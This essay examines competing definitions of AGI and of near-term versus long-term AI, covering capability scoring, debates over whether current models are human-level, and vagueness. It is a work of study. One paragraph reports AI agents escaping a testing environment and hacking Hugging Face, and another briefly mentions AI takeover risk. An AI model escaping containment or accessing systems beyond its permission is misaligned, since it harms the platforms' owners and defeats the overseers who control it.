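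Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This understates how hard the test is. If the ten scores were independent, only one person in 2^10, or 1,024, would beat the median on every one. People who score well on one faculty tend to score well on others, so the real share would be higher, but still less than half. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical profiles and publish none for an actual system. They consider existing tests inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

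### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues scored real systems. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this definition precise, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from the theory and score each out of ten points.

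| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, and half marks for induction. It earned nothing for adaptation, which graders can test with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from feedback. Most of the tasks for long-term memory storage, such as recalling a grocery list or the conflict in a film seen last weekend, are easy for people. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage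 because it cannot keep new information from one session to the next.

The fixed list of abilities is a strength because a developer can't pass by pointing only to the domains where its model does well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates definitions by how well they could settle disputes about AGI, credits this approach with taking its ten domains from earlier psychology.

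Adding up the points is harder to defend. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) notes that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would gain nine points towards AGI from its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that even a system scoring 90% overall could have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average.

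A geometric mean shows what is at stake in that choice. With each ability scored from 0 to 1, it is

*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × ... × *s*₁₀)^(1/10)

and a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-5 would therefore score 0% instead of 57%. If it then earned just one point for memory storage, its ordinary score would rise to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump to about 49%. Neither number is the true one. Each reflects a judgement about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

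This problem affects the measurement of progress more than the definition, because a system reaches 100% only with full marks in all ten abilities, whichever average the evaluator uses. But 100% is a stricter standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve it for someone who has mastered everything on the tests, which many graduates presumably have not.

Tools also make the scores harder to interpret. A model can partly compensate for missing long-term memory by keeping large amounts of text in its working memory, or for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn against mistaking them for general ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A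 model that kept good notes might therefore pass the memory test under Burnell and colleagues' approach but fail it under Hendrycks and colleagues'.

The published scores stop at GPT-5 and don't cover OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

### The argument that AI already has general intelligence

Some writers think these standards are too high. An earlier Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared the leading AI models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. On this view, a machine can be general while still being bad at many things.

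*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature*, makes a fuller case. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen wrote it with the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

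They offer no sharp test for this. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying "we recognize paradigm cases without needing exact boundaries". Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, though it is superhuman at arithmetic. We judge other people's intelligence from their behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside their heads, and the four authors want to judge machines the same way.

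The relevant behaviour must show breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. In an article for the authors' university, Erika Johnson explains that they allow a generally intelligent system to make mistakes, since experts do. They also do not require it to master every domain, work as a human brain does, or surpass humans.

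They then sort the evidence into three levels. The *Turing-test level* requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, and Johnson mentions an experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The *expert level* requires gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The *superhuman level* requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They say the best language models meet the first two levels, and they do not think the third is necessary, because few humans reach it. Chen states the conclusion conditionally: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

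The comparison with individuals is the best part of the argument, because it is unfair to deny a machine general intelligence for failing a test that most people would also fail. But the informal definition requires the ability to do nearly all of the ordinary cognitive tasks that people do. An individual can do these, while a language model may win an olympiad medal and still fail to remember yesterday's conversation. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the argument slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system might well be intelligent and fairly general without meeting the usual definition of AGI.

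Paradigm cases do not help much with a system that resembles a person in its breadth and a calculator in its odd gaps. In the comments at Daily Nous, Kenny Easwaran accepts that humans are more general than thermostats, but suggests that some animals and some AI systems may have a different range of abilities from ours. If so, we cannot rank them as more or less general than humans, and "human-level" has no clear meaning for them.

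### Four objections that the authors answer

The *Nature* comment answers ten objections. Four of them matter most here because they concern abilities that a human-level definition might require.

One objection is that language models lack agency. The authors agree that the models do not form independent goals, and that even AI agents typically act only once a user has started a task. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which only had to answer questions accurately. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objects that general intelligence might require the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. The comparison with the oracle does not rule this out.

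The reply is more convincing for ultimate goals than for the intermediate steps toward them. An employee whose manager sets every project can still be intelligent, so choosing one's own ultimate goals seems inessential. But the employee has to notice when a plan is failing and work out what to do next, which is a cognitive task by any ordinary standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous agency out of their scale without stating whether answering prompts is enough. Baum's definition does not mention autonomy, though he discusses Edward Parson's proposal that only long-term AI would be "self-directed or independently volitional".

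Another objection is that intelligence needs a body. The authors reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. This is a persuasive argument that intelligence does not require movement. But Daniel Story notes at Daily Nous that the authors defined AGI by the tasks humans can do, so they can hardly call it a bias to include physical tasks. The alien could be highly intelligent and still not meet their definition. Specialists disagree about whether to count motor skills. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude them, while Burnell and colleagues include motor movements among the outputs of their "generation" faculty.

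Critics also point to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with apparent confidence. The authors answer that such errors are becoming rarer and that people have false memories too. A better version of the objection is about knowing when one is likely to be wrong. Another commenter observes that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which parts of the subject she knows poorly, whereas a model's mistakes are hard to predict. Pointing to people's false memories does not answer this. In the scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations. This could change as models improve, so the objection counts against particular systems, not language models in general.

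The last of the four objections is that language models need vastly more examples than children do. The authors reply that slow learning does not mean less intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This holds for a finished skill, but if general intelligence includes coping with new tasks, speed of learning matters whenever a new task comes up. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks that a general system must perform, and GPT-5 could store nothing new in long-term memory.

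David Duffy offers a better defence of the claim that human-level intelligence is already here. He compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which badly impairs memory, and does not think that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Most people would agree that these patients are still generally intelligent. But Hendrycks and colleagues would not give such a patient 100% either, because a full score on their scale requires all the abilities of a healthy, well-educated adult. Much of the dispute is about whether "human-level" means as capable as *some* generally intelligent human, or as capable as a typical adult in every important respect.

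### Can behaviour show intelligence?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the behavioural approach altogether. In his comment at Daily Nous, he imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. It could do any task that someone carries out through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, so the right outputs do not guarantee intelligence.

Maudlin also rejects the charge of bias. If you know a shop sells realistic imitation fruit, you should stop trusting a quick look at an apple. Likewise, he argues, we may infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know a human brain produced it, but we need not infer it from the behaviour of a machine built by engineers.

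The look-up table is a counterexample to any *definition* of intelligence in terms of behaviour. It is also a problem for the authors' reply to critics who say that language models lack a model of the world. The authors hold that having a world model requires only the ability to answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different, but a large enough table could contain those answers too.

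It is much less clear that the example tells us anything about actual language models. Even if only ten words were plausible at each point in a conversation, there would be 10^100 possible conversations of 100 words, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so no real model can have stored a reply to each. Maudlin grants that the table would be impossibly large but argues that this is beside the point, because language models prove that an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller. This argument assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

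His point about evidence still holds. How a system works is relevant, and researchers can investigate it. In the same discussion, Cameron Buckner cites studies that alter the activity inside a language model and observe the results. He thinks researchers can responsibly conclude from such studies that the model is carrying out something like an algorithm. Such evidence could sway a reasonable person in either direction.

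Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, objects that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how the mind works, but engineers designed language models to predict the next piece of text, and he thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. In his view, to establish that a system is AGI, someone would have to show that its known mechanism cannot fully explain what it does.

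No machine could pass that test, because everything a machine does results from its mechanism. By the same standard, humans would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. "Predicting text" describes what developers trained the model to do, but not how the trained model does it, which Bergen says nobody can yet explain in detail.

These two objections may not matter much for Baum's purpose. Futurists care about advanced AI largely because of what it could do, and a look-up table that could design weapons or run a company would be just as important as a thinking machine. Morris and colleagues likewise judge systems by their capabilities, whatever the processes behind them. Someone who follows Maudlin would have to say that the look-up table was not human-level AI, and would then need another term for it.

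### Test scores and flexibility

Another reply accepts that capabilities are what count but denies that language models have the right ones. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make this case in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which expands on their short response in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that recent claims have weakened the term to mean high scores on known tests.

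They have good reasons to distrust the scores. Developers sometimes train models on the tests or very similar material. In medicine, researchers have found models that still answered correctly without key information, which suggests that they were not using it. These models also became unstable after small changes to the questions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a comparison of how people and models judge the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

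Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns, which they consider hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But low early returns would also fit the productivity J-curve, in which measured gains come late. Some of their evidence on how much of a job AI can do dates from 2023, so it is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

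Language models had produced correct proofs for some open mathematical problems. The mathematician Terence Tao attributed these mainly to rapid searching and recombination of existing techniques, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that such proofs do not show general problem-solving ability. That seems right for a few isolated proofs. But human mathematicians also spend much of their time recombining known techniques, and if a model did this well enough in many fields, it would be hard to deny that it had general problem-solving ability.

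Awkwardly for the critics, Gary Marcus is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, which defines AGI by success at a specified collection of tasks. The two positions are compatible as long as the tasks remain unfamiliar to the model, and Hendrycks and colleagues do tell evaluators to reword questions and use similar but distinct ones. Still, a system that scored 100% under those conditions would meet a definition that Marcus has endorsed.

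### Announcements in 2026

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, responded to the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She judged the model against OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and thought it fell short because people could do useful cognitive work that it could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. She also thought AI agents still lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

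Cotra thinks "AGI" is a vague term that is easy to water down, so she was not much interested in winning this argument. She proposes another milestone, a *self-sufficient AI population*, meaning AI systems, together with chips, power plants and robots, that could keep running and making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine materials, manufacture chips and repair the power grid. She thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

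Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI clearly excludes today's systems, and she expects that many people who believe AGI has arrived would find her forecast absurd. The milestone therefore exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" obscures. But it would leave out too much as a definition of long-term AI, because a system could surpass humans at every intellectual task and still depend on people to maintain its power supply. Cotra herself says that AI might take over the world before becoming self-sufficient. She designed the milestone to help forecast that risk, and it suits that purpose better than it suits Baum's.

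Industry leaders made bolder claims in September 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, spoke of an "AGI era". On September 6, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an article from the research and advisory company Forrester, criticises both men. It compares Huang's post to marketing because he never defined AGI. It also accuses Marcus of replacing the definition he helped to write with ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. If that is accurate, Marcus was asking for more than human-level ability. That would not support Huang, though, because he gave no standard. A score for GPT-6 Astra on the scale that Marcus helped to create would be more useful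 than either post.

### Whether Baum's objection now applies to his own definition

Baum set the catch-all definition aside because the AI of his time "arguably" met it. By that standard, a serious argument that existing AI meets a definition is enough to reject the definition. Chen and colleagues have now made such an argument about Baum's own human-level definition, so it has the same fault, even if their critics are right that the argument fails. If Chen and colleagues are right, language models are both near-term and long-term AI.

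A defender of Baum could choose a strict reading of "human-level", such as Competent AGI or a score of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. GPT-5 scores well below 100%. But strict readings of "major" and "transformative" could have rescued the catch-all definition in 2020, and would have been just as fair.

The objection is still weaker against Baum's definition than against the catch-all. Any AI that meets Baum's definition presumably meets the catch-all, but a narrow system could meet only the catch-all by reaching a milestone in one subject. Researchers have also attached scales and human comparison groups to the term "human-level", so people who disagree can at least say whether they are arguing about memory, agency or the choice of comparison group.

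Baum can also be defended because he classified AI from the viewpoint of 2019–2020, when nobody could point to a system with anything like the abilities that Chen and colleagues describe. A claim about the models of 2026 does not make him wrong about that period. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen adopted his definition word for word in 2022, when they could still treat human-level AI as a future development. A writer who adopts it in late 2026 has to argue that human-level AI is still to come, and has to state which humans and which tasks the comparison involves.

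## The case against a single near-term and long-term division

Both definitions Baum considered assume that one line can separate long-term AI from the rest. Prunkl and Whittlestone doubt that a single division can serve every purpose people have for the two labels. They say writers use "near-term" and "long-term" for clusters of issues, and each cluster combines several properties that don't always occur together. Near-term issues tend to arise soon, from current systems, and to have mostly immediate consequences. Long-term issues tend to arise far in the future, from much more advanced systems, and to have severe and lasting consequences.

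Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- *Capabilities*: whether an issue concerns current AI or much more advanced AI.
- *Impacts*: whether the consequences are immediate or lie much further in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether researchers understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate.
- *Extremity*: how large the consequences are.

Baum uses "impacts" differently from Prunkl and Whittlestone. In his list of six dimensions, it refers to the size of AI's effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity. Their "impacts" dimension is about when the effects occur.

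All four dimensions are spectrums, but even with only two values each, they would form 2^4 = 16 combinations, and the usual labels name two of them. Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the dimensions are connected, since anyone looking for the largest effects may have to accept more speculation. The labels would do little harm if nearly every real issue fell into the two named combinations, so the case against the division depends on whether important issues fall among the other fourteen.

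### Authors who change dimension

Prunkl and Whittlestone sorted published definitions by dimension and found that some authors use one dimension for "near-term" and another for "long-term". For example, Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues as those that society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The near-term definition is based on when an issue arises, while the long-term definition is based on what AI can do.

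| Author | "Near-term" refers to | "Long-term" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Baum (2018) | Capabilities | Capabilities |
| Brundage (2017) | Impacts | Capabilities |
| Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) | Certainty | Impacts and certainty |
| Parson and colleagues (2019) | Impacts | Extremity |

Brundage's definitions put some issues in both classes and others in neither. Society is already grappling with AI-generated disinformation, which may become much worse as AI advances, so it is both near-term and long-term. A problem that today's software first causes thirty years from now would be neither. Parson and colleagues also deliberately leave a gap between applications that exist or are imminent and the existential risks of extreme advances, because they wanted to study what lies in between. Prunkl and Whittlestone commend them for stating this clearly.

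Prunkl and Whittlestone's sorting is open to question. They put Baum's 2018 phrase "radically transformative long-term AI" under capabilities, although "transformative" describes an effect. Their scheme makes such ambiguities easier to notice, but readers can't use it to determine what an author meant.

Baum's 2020 definitions also switch dimensions, from feasibility to capability. The catch-all definition mixes two dimensions within a single term, because its milestone condition concerns capabilities and its effects condition concerns extremity. Someone told only that a system was long-term AI in this sense would not know whether it had reached a milestone, such as proving a theorem, or had an extreme effect, such as putting half a country out of work.

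### A visa program on the four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have long-lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. Visa decisions are a good test case. Stix and Maas mention the pushback in the United Kingdom against discriminatory visa algorithms. A simplified program of that kind might sort applications and disadvantage people of one nationality.

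On capabilities, the program is at the near-term end, because it is ordinary software that already exists.

Its impacts could last longer than the program does. Suppose it refuses 20% of applicants from one group and 10% from an equally qualified second group, after which the government scraps it. The officials who take over treat the two groups alike, but they refuse half of the people whose previous application failed and 10% of everyone else. If everybody applies again, the refusal rates are

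first group: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%

second group: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%

A gap of four percentage points remains even though no algorithm is in use. In this example the gap falls by 60% with each round, so it soon becomes negligible. The refusals would entrench inequality only if their effects lasted longer, for example if a lost university place lowered a family's income for decades.

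Some effects of a visa-screening program are more certain than others. An auditor can compare refusal rates now, but nobody can say with much confidence how those refusals will affect the next generation. How extreme the effects are depends on how widely such software is used. One visa office affects relatively few people, while similar software in banks, police forces and hiring departments could affect a large part of the population.

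Calling this program a near-term issue draws attention away from consequences that may be decades off, while calling it long-term suggests a technology that nobody has built yet. Baum's human-level definition excludes the program from long-term AI, but the catch-all definition could include it if its effects were large enough. Neither label conveys that the software is simple and its eventual consequences are uncertain.

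Researchers also disagree about whether such effects last. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone excluded algorithmic bias from transformative AI because past progress suggested that societies can largely reverse it. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat lasting harm as an open research question. Both positions are reasonable, but if the field divided its work into immediate problems and distant technologies, researchers might never investigate whether the harm lasts.

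Prunkl and Whittlestone found some evidence of this neglect when they charted research groups by the AI capabilities and impacts they study. They put the AI Now Institute in the corner for current systems and immediate impacts. They thought the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford worked mostly on long-run impacts, across a range of capabilities. They placed their own work in the area of longer-run impacts from current and moderately advanced AI, which they considered neglected. These placements are their own judgements about a few groups.

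Their argument against using the two labels to organise research is very strong. It is weaker against Baum's human-level definition, because he was classifying AI systems and said which property he was using. They mainly recommend being specific about what "near-term" and "long-term" mean. A definition by capability can do this, but the catch-all definition can do it only if its user also says which of the two conditions a system meets.

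### Why AGI may not be a milestone

In a 2025 essay prompted by OpenAI's model o3, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, argue that AGI is not a milestone on any definition, even one that specifies capabilities. They think reaching a milestone should give people a reason to act differently, and that a declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments none.

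They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The first explosion made the Manhattan Project's success obvious, and the bomb soon affected both the war and world politics. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability is clearly the one that matters, and economies take decades to absorb a new technology. They also don't expect the first country to build AGI to gain lasting dominance, because knowledge of how to build AI spreads quickly. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6–12 months behind the leading American ones.

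Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about safety on a distinction between *capability*, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and *power*, the ability to change the environment. Proving a theorem takes capability, while ordering materials or directing an experiment also takes power, which people can grant or withhold. They conclude that there is no critical level of capability at which human control becomes infeasible.

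They also find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. Definitions by effects describe the state of the world instead of a system. For example, no AI, however able, can do the whole job of a medical researcher if society forbids it to run large experiments on people. Definitions by inner workings are hard to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Definitions by test performance encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests without being useful. The catch-all definition's effects condition has the first problem, and its milestone condition risks the third if the milestone is a test score.

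An incident in July 2026 counts against a sharp separation of capability and power. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents used their capability to gain access outside the test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a better-designed environment would have contained them. That may be true, but such an environment gets harder to design as agents get better at breaking out.

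The same events support their doubts about AGI as the relevant threshold. The agents broke out when there was no agreement that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, it strengthened protections against misuse in cybersecurity because of the model's abilities in that field. A narrow threshold for hacking ability was enough to justify this. Narayanan and Kapoor want early warning of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. They concede that it could produce sudden changes, but point out that a system could be AGI without being close to recursive self-improvement, or close to it without being AGI.

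Even so, a boundary can be useful where change is gradual. People do not suddenly become wiser at the voting age, but elections need a rule about who may vote. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mainly shows that a boundary for long-term AI needs a similar purpose, because there will be no sudden jump in AI's effects to mark its place.

### Altman's remark and the Microsoft contract

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also dismissed the idea that declaring AGI matters. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for September 1, 2026. Altman added that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that people at OpenAI now talk more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Fortune (2025)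 reported that he had already called AGI "not a super-useful term" on CNBC the previous summer.

Two days after the podcast's release, his colleague Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

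The term "AGI" once had contractual consequences, however. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* explains that OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were to end once OpenAI was judged to have reached AGI. The 2023 contract reportedly tied AGI to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that payments would run through 2030 regardless of technological progress. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, a declaration of AGI could therefore have ended large payments, but only because the two companies had agreed that it would.

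Altman's remark is weak evidence that AGI cannot be defined well. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people use the term, and Hendrycks and colleagues had given AGI a detailed definition almost a year earlier. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, gave Information Age a more useful criticism. She notes that what counts as "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so the threshold could move without any change in the AI.

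### The need for short labels

A funder needs names for its programmes, and a minister may have time for two categories but not sixteen. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that researchers need to divide up a large field, but they could reply that a more exact label need not be much longer. "Lasting effects of current AI" would fit in the title of a grant programme and covers the visa example, which "near-term AI" describes badly.

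Another reply, from Stix and Maas, is that people can often agree on a policy without settling which camp's concerns matter more. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which the parties agree on a practical measure and set aside their disagreement about the reasons for it. This makes sense when the underlying dispute looks too hard to resolve and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples.

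Presentists and futurists can, for example, both support a transparency law against opaque AI tools for steering people's behaviour. A presentist may want to protect citizens from manipulation by companies, while a futurist may worry that a future government could use the same tools to lock in its values indefinitely. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities for agreement on AI research publication norms, military uses of AI and disinformation.

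They think cooperation matters because policymakers may treat a divided community as a set of interest groups. One of their historical examples is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, who largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. They contrast this with a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003 that reduced the field to a caricature. A few selected cases cannot show that unity usually causes success, but they make it plausible that unity can help.

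Stix and Maas acknowledge that these agreements can break down when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out how far they extend. An early compromise may also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. If the parties agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", they give up the debate without getting a policy.

The proposal is also little help to a funder who can afford only one of two projects. Both sides can support the same transparency law without giving up much, but a grant for work on visa algorithms leaves less money for work on superintelligence. The funder has to compare how certain and how large each project's benefits are, and the labels do not make that easier.

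### How divided the communities are

Stix and Maas suspect people overstate the differences between the two communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure a closely related division. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest, 9.5% of the total, as mixed.

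They then studied co-authorship among authors with at least two papers in the set. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a group. Chains of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The two communities are therefore moderately harder to connect than chance would predict.

Other results look less like a schism. In this network, 51% of authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, and call these links extremely fragile. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

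The study also measures a division by subject, which is only loosely related to time. Work on protecting today's chatbots from attack can count as safety research, and work on the lasting effects of biased algorithms can count as ethics. The 83.1% figure therefore does not measure the share of researchers who stay on one side of the near-term/long-term line.

Roytburg and Miller suspect that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, and point to separate conferences, funding streams and university departments. Co-authorship data cannot establish this, since two people may decline to work together for either kind of reason. If they are right, clearer terms would prevent some misunderstandings but leave much of the separation in place. They propose more practical steps, including shared tests that would require a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly.

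## What is vague in the definition, and when the vagueness matters

Baum complains that the words "major", "large" and "transformative" in the catch-all definition are vague. Philosophers usually call a word vague if it has *borderline cases*, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but our use of the word doesn't set a number of hairs that would decide the cases in between.

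More information can settle some doubtful cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese calculates his body mass index. An *absolute* borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. Labour statistics might show whether an AI program has put 50,000 translators out of work, but people who agreed on that number might still not know whether to call it a large effect.

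Vague words also give rise to the *sorites paradox*, named after the Greek word for a heap. Applied to job loss, it runs:

1. Software that displaces one worker does not have a large effect.
2. If displacing *n* workers is not a large effect, then displacing *n* + 1 workers is not a large effect either.
3. Therefore, displacing a billion workers is not a large effect.

The conclusion is absurd, so the second step must be wrong. But in standard logic, rejecting that step implies that there is an exact number at which one more lost job makes the effect large. Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, accept that this number exists but say we cannot know it. Most find this incredible and look for another solution. On either view, Baum could not have found a threshold by analyzing the word "large" more carefully.

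### True on every reading or only on some

*Supervaluationism*, a popular theory of vagueness, suggests a way to interpret Baum's claim that the AI of his time "arguably" met the definition. A *reading* of a vague word is one way of making it exact. One reading of "large" might require a million lost jobs, and another ten million. A reading is acceptable only if it gets the clear cases right, so no acceptable reading counts one lost job as large. Supervaluationists hold that a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable reading, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

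"Arguably" could mean that current systems met the definition on some acceptable readings but not on others. This fits Baum's wording better than the claim that they met it on every acceptable reading, which would have given him little reason to hedge. He may instead have been unsure about the facts, such as how much AI had changed by 2020. But if he meant that current systems met the definition on some readings, his claim is modest and hard to refute, because it requires only one lenient but fair reading and one system that satisfies it.

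The "or" in the definition makes it easier to find a reading on which a system qualifies. Suppose a system meets the milestone condition on half of the acceptable readings of "major", and the effects condition on half of the acceptable readings of "large and transformative". How strictly someone reads one condition does not seem to constrain how they read the other, so we can pair the readings freely. The system fails the definition only when it fails both conditions, which happens in a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½), so it meets the definition in the other three quarters. These fractions are only illustrative, because there is no natural way to count readings.

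It is much harder to show that a system meets the definition on *every* reading. The system must meet either the milestone condition or the effects condition on every acceptable reading of that condition. If it fails an acceptable reading of each, a critic can adopt both readings, and the system then meets neither condition.

### Five choices

Baum's three words leave at least five things open:

- *How much* is enough. A threshold for "large" could be a million jobs or a hundred million.
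- *On which scale*. An achievement could be major because it was difficult or because a whole science can build on it. Effects could show up in wages, deaths or military power. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels help here by separating how broad a change is from how extreme it is.
- *Compared with what*. A program could be a huge advance on earlier software but a small change compared with the industrial revolution.
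- *Actual or potential effects*.
- *What is judged*. This could be one system, a group of related technologies or AI as a whole.

Only the first of these is clearly vagueness. The others are closer to ambiguity, where an expression has several possible meanings. The difference matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended. Someone who says that by "child" they meant a person's offspring of any age is still using the word literally. But ordinary usage sets no exact age at which childhood ends, so a speaker who wants a cut-off at eighteen has to stipulate it for a particular purpose. Baum could have removed much of the uncertainty in his definition by specifying the scale, the comparison and the thing to be judged, but he would still have had to stipulate a threshold.

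Whether the definition counts actual or potential effects probably matters most when classifying new systems. Baum's phrase "has large and transformative effects" most naturally means actual effects, and his comparison of how AI affects society in each period also suggests this. But if only actual effects count, a system can become long-term AI years after its release without any change to its code. A government that built a powerful surveillance program and kept it switched off would not have long-term AI until it turned the program on.

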